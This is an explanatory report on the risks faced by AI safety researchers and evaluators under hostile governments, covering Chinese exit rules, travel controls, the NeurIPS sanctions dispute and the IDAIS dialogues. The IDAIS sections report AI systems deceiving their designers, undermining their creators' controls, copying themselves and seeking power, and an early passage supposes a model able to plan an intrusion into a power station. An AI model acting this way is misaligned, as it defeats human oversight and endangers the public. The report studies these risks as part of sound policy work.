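# Protecting AI safety researchers and evaluators who work under hostile governments

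## Who is at risk and how outside groups work with them

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Evaluators test systems for dangerous abilities, failures and weak safeguards. Both rely on colleagues elsewhere to check their results and act on them. Some researchers and evaluators live under governments that can punish them for sharing their findings or working with foreigners. Here, a hostile government is one that uses its power to punish or obstruct a person's safety research or foreign contacts, whatever its form of rule. Universities, non-profit institutes and other partners beyond that government's direct reach can still work with people at risk. How they do so affects those people's safety, as well as transparency (how far outsiders can see who did the work, how, and with whose money) and accountability (whether someone identifiable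 must answer for errors or misconduct).

Suppose an evaluator at a laboratory supervised by a ministry tests a language model before its release. She finds that the model can plan and carry out an intrusion into a power station's control system, which earlier versions could not do. She repeats the test and gets the same result.

She could tell the developer, which is best placed to fix the model but has a commercial reason to play the result down. She could tell the ministry, which would give her some legal cover but might then classify the finding and stop others from acting on it. Publishing with a foreign group would let others check the work and protect their own systems, but it would also put her name beside a foreign organisation's on a document her government may not want published. She could pass the result to an intermediary, who would release it without her name but with less detail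 for readers to check. Or she could stay silent, which is probably safest for her but leaves the power stations at the same risk. The order in which she acts also matters, because if she asks the ministry first and it says no, publishing afterwards becomes open disobedience.

### Why a test result can look like an offence

Most existing work on protecting evaluators concerns companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values outside evaluators for their independence from developers, and notes that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who do it risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for good-faith testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that this protection cover both lawsuits and account suspensions.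 It suggests that companies could offer much of it by contract, including a commitment not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation.

None of this binds a prosecutor. Even if the developer signed a generous safe harbor, the ministry could still have the evaluator arrested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that legal risk can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. That warning applies here too, since a person who fears prison has more reason to do so than a person who fears a lawsuit. The threat of reprisal can therefore make the evidence less reliable even when no reprisal follows.

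A government may treat a researcher's finding as a state secret. A model that can break into a power station is a potential weapon, and a description of its weak safeguards is useful to an attacker. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how Beijing has built AI into its plans for economic modernisation and national security, so officials might want to keep more facts about AI secret. The same finding may also contain trade secrets, since a useful test report describes how the developer built the system and where it fails. Commercial and state interests are hard to separate in a laboratory under state supervision, especially where the government regards AI as a key driver of growth, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported of China.

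The third possibility is that officials read the finding as political criticism. A prize-winning paper by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argues that the technical methods developers use to stop a model from helping someone build a bomb can also suppress legitimate questions about history or politics. Their university, LMU, summarised the paper in *The other side of AI safety*. According to Wang, ideological control and regime security are core to what the Chinese government means by "AI safety". An evaluator who reports that a filter is easy to bypass may therefore be unintentionally reporting a failure of censorship.

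She also may not know which reading will prevail. Glasius, de Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Research, Ethics and Risk in the Authoritarian Field*, drew on their own fieldwork in seven countries and found that arbitrariness affected their work more than repression as such. The forbidden topics, or "red lines", also change. Glasius and her co-authors recall that Kazakhstan's authorities tried to open up between 2007 and 2011, while they sought the chairmanship of a European security organisation, and tolerated less dissent afterwards. A partnership may therefore become unsafe before the paper comes out.

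### Means of reprisal

Reprisal is harm to a person, or to their family or colleagues, because of their work or disclosures. In rough order of severity, a government can use the following means:

1. It can cut off funding, by ending a grant or quietly declining to renew it.
2. It can reach a person's employment, through dismissal or a blocked promotion, and Glasius and her co-authors found that officials in China and Iran often avoided foreign academics because a meeting might count against them later.
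3. It can restrict travel, as Saudi Arabia did when it released Salma Al-Shehab, a Leeds doctoral student whom it had imprisoned for tweets supporting women's rights, and banned her from leaving for eight years, according to the free-expression group Index on Censorship.
4. It can designate the outside partner, as Russia does under its law on "undesirable organisations", so that taking part in the partner's work becomes an offence.
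5. It can arrest and prosecute the researcher, often on suspicion of spying, the ground that China gave for detaining the American political scientist Min Zin, whom its authorities arrested in June 2026 while he was travelling for academic purposes, according to Scholars at Risk (2026), a network that records attacks on academics.
6. It can put pressure on relatives, which half of 105 Chinese exiles described to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, according to CIVICUS Lens, the analysis site of a global civil society alliance.
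7. It can pursue the person abroad, a practice of which the research group Freedom House recorded 126 new physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, as CIVICUS Lens also reported.

Governments do not apply these measures in order of severity. Al-Shehab's travel ban came after prison, and Index on Censorship also describes "secondary" bans on the families of people who have given offence. The milder measures are likely to be more common, because they take little effort and officials can explain them away; a grant committee, for example, does not need to say why it preferred another applicant.

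### Open, intermediated and covert partnerships

In an open partnership, the parties and their roles are public. The evaluator and a foreign institute both sign the paper, name their funders and answer questions about it, so readers know whom to ask if the result is wrong. Because the government can also read the author list, this arrangement suits work that officials approve of or at least tolerate. Openness may also offer some protection, since a collaboration listed on a conference programme is harder to present as a conspiracy.

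An intermediated partnership works through a third party who passes on, checks or publishes the work. Readers can see the intermediary but not always the source, so they rely on the intermediary for the finding's provenance (where it came from and who handled it). Readers lose less if the intermediary has access to the same model, because it can then rerun the test and publish the result on its own authority. Without that access, it can only vouch for someone it will not name. Withholding the name protects the source only if the anonymity set, the group of people who could plausibly be the source, is fairly large, and a laboratory may have let only four people run the test.

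In a covert partnership, someone hides the cooperation, or its real sponsor, from the government, the public or one of the participants. Hiding the sponsor from a participant is particularly serious, because a researcher who believes a university is paying for her work, when a foreign ministry is, cannot judge the danger she is in and has not agreed to it. Secrecy can also increase the danger, because a government can more easily accuse people of espionage when their conduct resembles it.

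The fieldwork literature distinguishes discretion from deceit. Glasius and her co-authors find it hard to imagine circumstances that would justify "undercover" research, but they do present their interests in neutral, rather dull terms, provided that what they say is true. For example, before one of them wrote to officials in Kazakhstan, an adviser suggested that she ask how the governing party contributed to effective government instead of asking about its authoritarian functions. Some readers may consider that example closer to deceit than the researchers do. An AI partnership can still apply the same principle, under which partners may give a sensitive paper a technical title but may not lie about who is paying for it.

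### Who carries the risk

The outside partner can usually leave, but local collaborators "have to continue to live and work in the country", as Glasius and her co-authors put it, and may face consequences long after the project ends. A collaborator's consent is not enough, because inexperienced people may not see the risk, and experienced ones may agree to more than is safe, out of friendship or because they are being paid. Glasius and her co-authors conclude that the visiting researcher should listen to local judgement and also assess separately whether the task is safe.

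For example, when volunteers in Kazakhstan carried out a door-to-door survey for one of the researchers and a colleague, the two gave them security training and letters on university letterhead stating that the two researchers took sole responsibility if the police stopped anyone. The survey passed without incident. Such a letter might well satisfy a local police officer who wonders why strangers are knocking on doors, but it would do little for an AI evaluator suspected of passing secrets abroad. A foreign institute that offers to "take responsibility" for her should be honest about how limited that responsibility would be.

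Outsiders also misjudge what is safe. The team's China researcher grew up in the country, but when she showed her survey questions to Chinese specialists, they laughed and said she had been abroad too long, because questions she thought were neutral could not be asked directly. Sometimes the outside partner never learns what went wrong. Another team member paid a journalist in Morocco, a contact of ten years, for joint research. The journalist sent some early work and then dropped out of contact for almost a year. The team member suspected that officials had warned the journalist but could not confirm it.

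A foreign passport does not fully protect someone, particularly if they have family in the country. *US expert on underground nuclear tests detained in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026, for CNN) reports that Chinese authorities detained Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist who lived in Boston, at the airport after he had visited his parents in Beijing. Risk therefore depends on family ties and travel as well as citizenship. An institute that sends its one Chinese-born employee to meet a Chinese evaluator, because she speaks the language, may be sending the employee most at risk.

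### The record on AI

Three English-language searches found no documented reprisals against people for AI safety research as such. The searches could easily have missed cases reported only in Chinese, Russian, Persian or Arabic.

The closest case is that of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She criticised facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019, and later warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national cyber-identification system would expand state control. Wang writes that authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and that state media attacked her. Lao was criticising how the state uses technology, which is quite different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. Other AI cases are even less similar. Reported Chinese limits on foreign travel by staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek are related to the strategic importance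 of their work, not to anything they have said about safety, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. In San Francisco, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term in August 2026 for a protest offence after she and other activists chained the doors of OpenAI's offices, as IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reported.

The absence of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, as Chen's case shows. Chinese authorities detained him in November 2024 and charged him with espionage in May 2025, but the first public report, Arab News' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026), came in July 2026. A public count of detained nuclear-monitoring scientists a month earlier would have left him out, even though the American president had by then raised his case with Xi Jinping, according to a non-profit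 working with his family.

The counting methods also have gaps. In *Five Questions on Transnational Repression*, Michaelsen (2024) explains that databases of cross-border repression depend on reports by the media and human rights groups, but the governments responsible have good reason to act in secret and often restrict the people who would report on them. Interviews with exiles pick up threats and online abuse that counts of physical incidents leave out, but both may miss a lost grant or a stalled career. Deterrence also hides cases. Wang argues that criticism like Lao's has become rare because of what happened to people like Lao. When an evaluator stays silent, there is no punishment to record.

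A more reassuring explanation probably accounts for part of the zero. Few people do this work under hostile governments, and the field is young. China also tolerates a good deal of public discussion of AI risk. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, analysed more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources and found credible and urgent summaries of Western safety work, although the coverage often avoided the topics of competition with the United States and Communist Party control. But China's tolerance of general discussion about catastrophic risk is weak evidence that it would tolerate a researcher publishing a specific flaw in a named national model with a foreign co-author.

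Cases from nuclear safety, public health, conservation, software security and internet measurement are useful here because these fields have longer records, with trials, appeals and careers that outsiders can follow for years, but the comparisons need care. Chen's work looks close to AI evaluation, since he improved methods for detecting something that a government might prefer to conceal. However, the State Department and the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded his research, and one of his reports used data from seismic stations in China. His supporters suspect that his detention was linked to that research, and Valerio and McCarthy record China's denial that it detained him wrongfully. His work also differs technically from AI evaluation, because seismic waves cross borders and a scientist in Boston can study a test site from a distance, whereas an evaluator needs access to the model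 itself, and the laboratory may be able to tell from its own logs who had that access.

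## Chinese AI researchers who need permission to travel

An evaluator who wants a second opinion on an alarming result may prefer to ask in person before putting anything in writing. Some people in Chinese AI now need official permission to travel abroad to do this. China has published one set of exit rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Journalists have reported several other controls, but they cite unnamed sources, so the scope of those controls is less certain. A researcher may learn about the unpublished controls only when an official contacts her.

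### Controls reported by the press

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarised the report, the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and there was no formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, and that the United States might detain someone as leverage in negotiations.

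DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI developer, has reportedly held employees' passports. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* noted that China's state-owned enterprises are known to do this with senior executives. Holding a passport differs legally from an exit ban, a government order that stops a person from leaving the country. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analysed the new exit rules for the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that an employer's custody of travel documents has a separate legal basis and that border officers enforce only formal restrictions. An employee without a passport still cannot leave, and she has no government decision to contest.

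Manus is an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of its co-founders from leaving China. At the time, regulators were reviewing whether the deal had broken investment rules, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, a Reuters report. China blocked the purchase in April. The case had no reported connection with safety research, but it suggests that officials may restrict people with technical knowledge while deciding what may happen to their company.

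In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that government agencies had told some start-up founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Some engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as for their seniority or employer. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many people the policy would cover.

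*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report, published in The Business Times, said that by September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone already restricted. China has long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and their relatives. A researcher whose family must stay behind may be less willing to remain abroad or speak freely there, although the report did not give that as the purpose of the rule.

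Both Bloomberg reports rely on people who asked for anonymity, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to either. The second report supports the first less than an independent one would, because it came from the same news organisation and may have used the same sources. Still, the details are specific enough for an outside partner to plan around. Before inviting someone from a leading Chinese AI company, a foreign institute should ask whether she needs approval, but should not assume she is free to answer.

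### The exit rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration on 29 June 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The newsletter Sinocism printed the official Chinese text beside an English translation, as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Article 4 gives three grounds on which authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving:

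| Ground | Who can impose the ban | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after a body such as an embassy verifies the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
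| A breach of export control, technology import and export, or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other relevant State Council departments | No period stated |

The last ground matters most to AI researchers, and specialists disagree about when it applies. Song and Guan conclude that it covers only someone who has broken a relevant rule, so authorities cannot stop a person merely because of her occupation or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, describes Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific law, such as export control, has been broken. The wording of the ground favours Song and Guan, because it requires a breach as well as a danger. However, it does not require a court to find the breach first, or even an earlier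 penalty, which the ground on border offences does require. A department that suspects a researcher of leaking technology could apparently decide for itself that she had done so and ban her from leaving.

The right to appeal is also uncertain. Article 6 requires the authority to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis of the decision, along with the "avenues of redress". It does not name the body that would hear a challenge or set a deadline for one. It also lets the authority withhold notice if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport, and she could not easily contest reasons she had never seen. Officials can readily describe a technology case as a national security matter, so the exception may cover many of the people who most need the notice. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown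 University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that people could face bans without the basic procedural protections that the text promises.

The exit law that the National People's Congress Standing Committee (1985) adopted already let State Council departments refuse exit to anyone whose departure they believed would harm national security or cause major loss to national interests. Song and Guan trace the present rules to a provision in the current exit and entry law. The 2026 regulation ties the power to refuse exit to technology rules and provides for written reasons, except where the security exception applies. For some people, this could be a modest improvement over an unexplained refusal.

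It is still unclear how officials will use the regulation. After it took effect, Hamamoto looked for implementing rules and reported cases and found neither (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026). His company sells export-control services, but this commercial interest does not make the finding less plausible. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would know how China used its "wide remit" only once there were cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

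Song and Guan find no general exit-approval system in the regulation, and Article 4 does not let authorities ban someone from leaving China for being married to an AI executive. The reported approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on other powers or on informal instructions, so a researcher who complies with the regulation could still need permission to attend a workshop abroad.

### Leakage, recruitment and ordinary contact

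Beijing says it is concerned about people taking technology out of the country. In an official question-and-answer text reposted by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026), the government cited people who had illegally transferred technology overseas after leaving China, and others whom criminals had tricked into working in gambling and fraud operations abroad. The Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion in China, said the rules targeted illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The Globe and Mail's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) linked the earlier limits on AI engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching them.

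Other governments also worry about technology leaking abroad. Hamamoto notes that American rules can treat a technical briefing to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, although they exempt fundamental research. He writes that the United States and Japan control the transfer of technology, while China now also controls whether people who know about it can leave.

That difference explains why the Chinese rules can affect people who do not intend to leak anything. Officials cannot tell in advance what a traveller will say, so the surest way for them to prevent a disclosure is to stop the trip. The underlying laws are also broad. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (Export Control Law, 2020) covers technical data and applies when a Chinese citizen supplies a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation. The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*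 (technology trade rules, 2001) include transfers of trade secrets and technical services. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access, portable devices or even spoken communication could count as a cross-border transfer, and they list AI research staff among those who need particular attention.

Most safety findings probably contain no controlled technology. But some reveal how the developer built the model, so an evaluator would need to know before travelling which details she could share. A cautious employer might find it easier to refuse the trip than to check the findings.

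Conferences have fixed dates, so a late answer to a travel request has the same effect as a refusal. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, will hold its 2026 workshops between 11 and 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). A researcher told by officials to avoid the United States could choose Sydney or Paris, but the approval requirement reported in May applies to overseas travel generally. Her co-authors might also prefer a colleague who is sure to be able to present the paper.

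Article 3 of the new regulation requires travellers to give a true reason for their trip, and officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check it. The article also adds a risk for hosts, because anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. The letter can still describe the visit neutrally, but inviting an evaluator to "a machine-learning seminar" when the plan is to spend three days testing a Chinese model could give officials a reason to stop her.

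A visiting post is likely to worry officials more, because a six-month fellowship at a foreign institute can look like the start of recruitment. Song and Guan recommend a legal review before an employee takes a long-term role abroad, or leaves to join an overseas competitor or take part in joint research. Someone already abroad has to consider what might happen on a visit home, since the ground on unlawful activity overseas applies from the date of return. An exit ban would also prevent researchers still in China from benefiting from most proposals for granting asylum to AI researchers.

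Private conversation is probably the hardest benefit of travel to replace. Two evaluators can compare unfinished results over dinner, or one can warn the other that a published figure looks wrong, without leaving a written record. A video call is easier to monitor, and China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities may limit what a Chinese researcher can say on it. If officials let only trusted people travel, foreign researchers will also hear from an unrepresentative group and may mistake its views for those of Chinese researchers in general.

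Outside partners can reduce some of these problems. They can let a co-author present the paper without asking why the researcher is absent, hold meetings in China, and ask the researcher before sending an invitation that her employer will see. Song and Guan also advise key technical staff to check whether their material is controlled and to keep a record of that review. The record might help a researcher defend herself if she is accused of leaking, but it would also show her employer what she had planned to discuss and perhaps with whom.

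### Whether safety staff face different treatment

No source shows that Chinese officials treat safety staff differently from other AI staff. The reports on travel approval do not mention safety staff, and Article 4 does not distinguish between building a model and testing it.

If officials select people for their importance to the country, as Bloomberg reported, they might overlook a university researcher who writes about risk in general terms. They could consider an evaluator with access to an unreleased DeepSeek model as sensitive as the engineers who built it. Senior Chinese scientists have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings with foreign counterparts, but their permission to travel is weak evidence that a junior evaluator would be allowed to go abroad.

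### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly appeared to exclude the employers of some researchers in China, who could not have taken part even with permission to leave the country. A foundation in San Diego runs the conference and must follow American sanctions law. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cited.

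On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook for the 2026 conference. It said that the conference could not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a broad government database of them. The database listed dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China reported that the policy appeared to bar their collaborators too, so a university researcher could have had a paper refused because of a co-author's employer.

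The legal argument depended on treating peer review as a service. American law forbids organisations in the United States to provide services to "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), the people and bodies on one sanctions list. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review, editing and publishing among those services. The database the handbook linked to covered many more institutions than the SDN list.

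Chinese professional bodies reacted within days, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The federation threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organisers changed the policy. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would drop NeurIPS from its own list.

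On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative work in applications to CAST programmes. The one exception was that CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scholarly society had assessed it.

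NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day. Baptista reported for Reuters that it did so soon after CAST's announcement. In its apology, NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. It corrected the link and limited the exclusion to SDNs and those who represent or are affiliated with them.

The correction restored access for many Chinese institutions, but probably not all. According to The Wire China, NeurIPS described the SDN list as aimed at terrorist groups and drug traffickers, but Global Times counted 873 Chinese entities on it. The clause was still on a NeurIPS website in September 2026. Even the corrected text wrongly places the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which maintains the list, in the State Department instead of the Treasury. Conference organisers are not sanctions specialists, and a small error in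 their paperwork can exclude hundreds of people.

CAST kept its measures after the apology. It had not forbidden anyone to attend, but losing funding and professional credit can deter a young academic almost as much as a ban. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the NeurIPS review process told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared others would consider it "politically incorrect" and it would harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided because his co-authors came from different institutions and regions and faced different constraints. These accounts come from a few people and predate the May deadline, so they do not show how many papers the conference lost because of the dispute.

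American researchers have also become more cautious. Ren Mengye of New York University, communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-Chinese cooperation on AI peaked in 2019, well before the travel controls and the NeurIPS dispute.

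A proposed American rule could restrict cooperation further. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, said the rule would expand an existing ban on using NASA money for bilateral projects with China to cover all federal agencies. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, including some from scientists and scientific bodies. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that about 88 percent were negative. If the rule takes effect in December 2026 as planned, an American evaluator could be unable to use a federal grant for a joint safety project with a Chinese colleague, even if Beijing had approved both the project and the colleague's travel.

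## Scientific dialogues held with government approval

A researcher who needs permission to travel is more likely to get it for a meeting her government already accepts. One example is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially, often with their governments' knowledge, while diplomats handle the official negotiations.

These dialogues protect participants in several ways. The government knows about the meeting, so participants have whatever protection comes from meeting openly. The organisers agree on the agenda beforehand, so a participant can clear her topics with her employer. Participants usually promise not to reveal who said what, which lets someone try out an idea without the press attributing it to her. They then publish a joint statement, and everyone who signs shares responsibility for the wording.

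None of this gives her legal immunity. Even if the other guests promise not to quote her, a security service can still question her when she gets home.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss extreme risks from AI. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in 2023. The table draws on IDAIS's own account of the first four meetings and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

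| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | The four conveners | Joint action on extreme risks |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
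| London | April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. This rules out one obvious conflict of interest but does not identify the donors. A Chinese scientist may have to explain at home who funds the forum, so the organisers should give her the donors' names before she accepts an invitation.

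The evidence that the Chinese government approved of the dialogues is indirect but fairly strong. Chinese institutions helped host both meetings in China, and the scientists met senior Chinese officials after each one. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has signed several of the statements.

At Oxford, the signatories warned that future AI systems might escape human control, and that users could easily bypass the safety filters of existing ones, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records. In Beijing they became more specific. The text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

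1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

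The fifth line supports the others, because a test for dangerous abilities is little use if the model can hide them. The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, and asked both developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also recommended visiting-researcher programmes, but China's reported travel approval requirements have since made these harder to run.

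In Venice, the scientists called for emergency agreements between countries, stronger safety guarantees from developers and research on how to verify safety claims. By the Shanghai meeting, they described deception as a present problem, citing evidence that some existing systems could undermine their creators' controls and tended to do so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories asked for safety testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

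The London statement deals mainly with misuse by people. Its signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to sign a legal compact setting thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. The subject suits a government-approved dialogue because neither Beijing nor Washington has to accept blame for what criminals and terrorists might do.

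Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and in an official Chinese translation, and the two differ slightly. The signatories ask states to commit to "prevention efforts" in the English version and to working together on prevention in the Chinese version. The English text refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese text to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences look more like translation slips than political edits. Still, a Chinese participant should check both versions before signing, because officials at home will probably read the Chinese one.

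### Concordia AI and China's safety bodies

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, connects the Chinese and foreign groups. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Concordia AI cited the Beijing red lines as a possible basis for international agreement. During the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it held a workshop on AI emergencies with groups from Tsinghua, Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. The organisers used Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

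Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Evaluators in China can therefore publish on cyberattacks, biological risks and deception, at least when a prominent laboratory supports the work. That is some reassurance for evaluators at such institutions, but less for those whose employers have not approved their results.

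China's official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews, found that it was a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua, whose main function was to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, the association did not test models itself, but some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. Their tests covered dangerous chemicals, but also outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image.

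Singer and colleagues could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. A month after they published, an official of China's state planning commission said publicly that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI reports that no official had confirmed this before. The association also released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments, in which 22 companies promised, among other things, to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. An employee of one of these companies could cite that promise when asking to attend a meeting, though it would not oblige her employer to agree.

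Meetings inside China help people who cannot easily leave. Participants need no exit approval and can go home the same evening if the discussion becomes uncomfortable. According to IDAIS's lists, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing but not in Oxford or Venice. However, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, so location was not the only factor. Company staff may also have less time for a trip to Italy.

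Foreign visitors also get access to officials whom a Chinese researcher might never meet. Around the time of the Shanghai conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official summaries do not show which risks they discussed.

Meeting in China, however, shifts some of the danger to the guests, as Youlin Chen's case suggests. The government can also refuse visas, and local security services can watch who talks to whom. IDAIS has alternated between China and other countries since its Oxford meeting, which spreads these risks but doesn't remove them.

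### Pugwash and the evidence for influence

The organisers of AI dialogues often look to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there to discuss nuclear weapons. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet delegates, who travelled with the Communist Party's approval. Most were senior people whom the leadership trusted, and some could report directly to it afterwards. Western participants knew this and came anyway, because delegates with access to the leadership were more useful to them.

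Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. But the article asserts this influence without demonstrating it, and Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice dialogue. The conferences and one of their founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which shows that the Nobel committee admired the work but not that any treaty depended on it.

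During the test-ban talks, an idea that scientists had helped to develop reached the American and Soviet leaders. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground explosions with fewer foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered in a letter to President Kennedy to accept a few such stations. The governments still could not agree on inspections, and they reached a treaty in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which the stations were meant to detect.

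Pugwash's link to the limits on missile defence is weaker. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences against missiles would lead each side to build more missiles. Three years later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems in talks with President Johnson. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit them. Pugwash may well have made the argument familiar in Moscow, but by then the cost of the systems, doubts about whether they worked and years of official negotiation had also moved the two countries towards an agreement.

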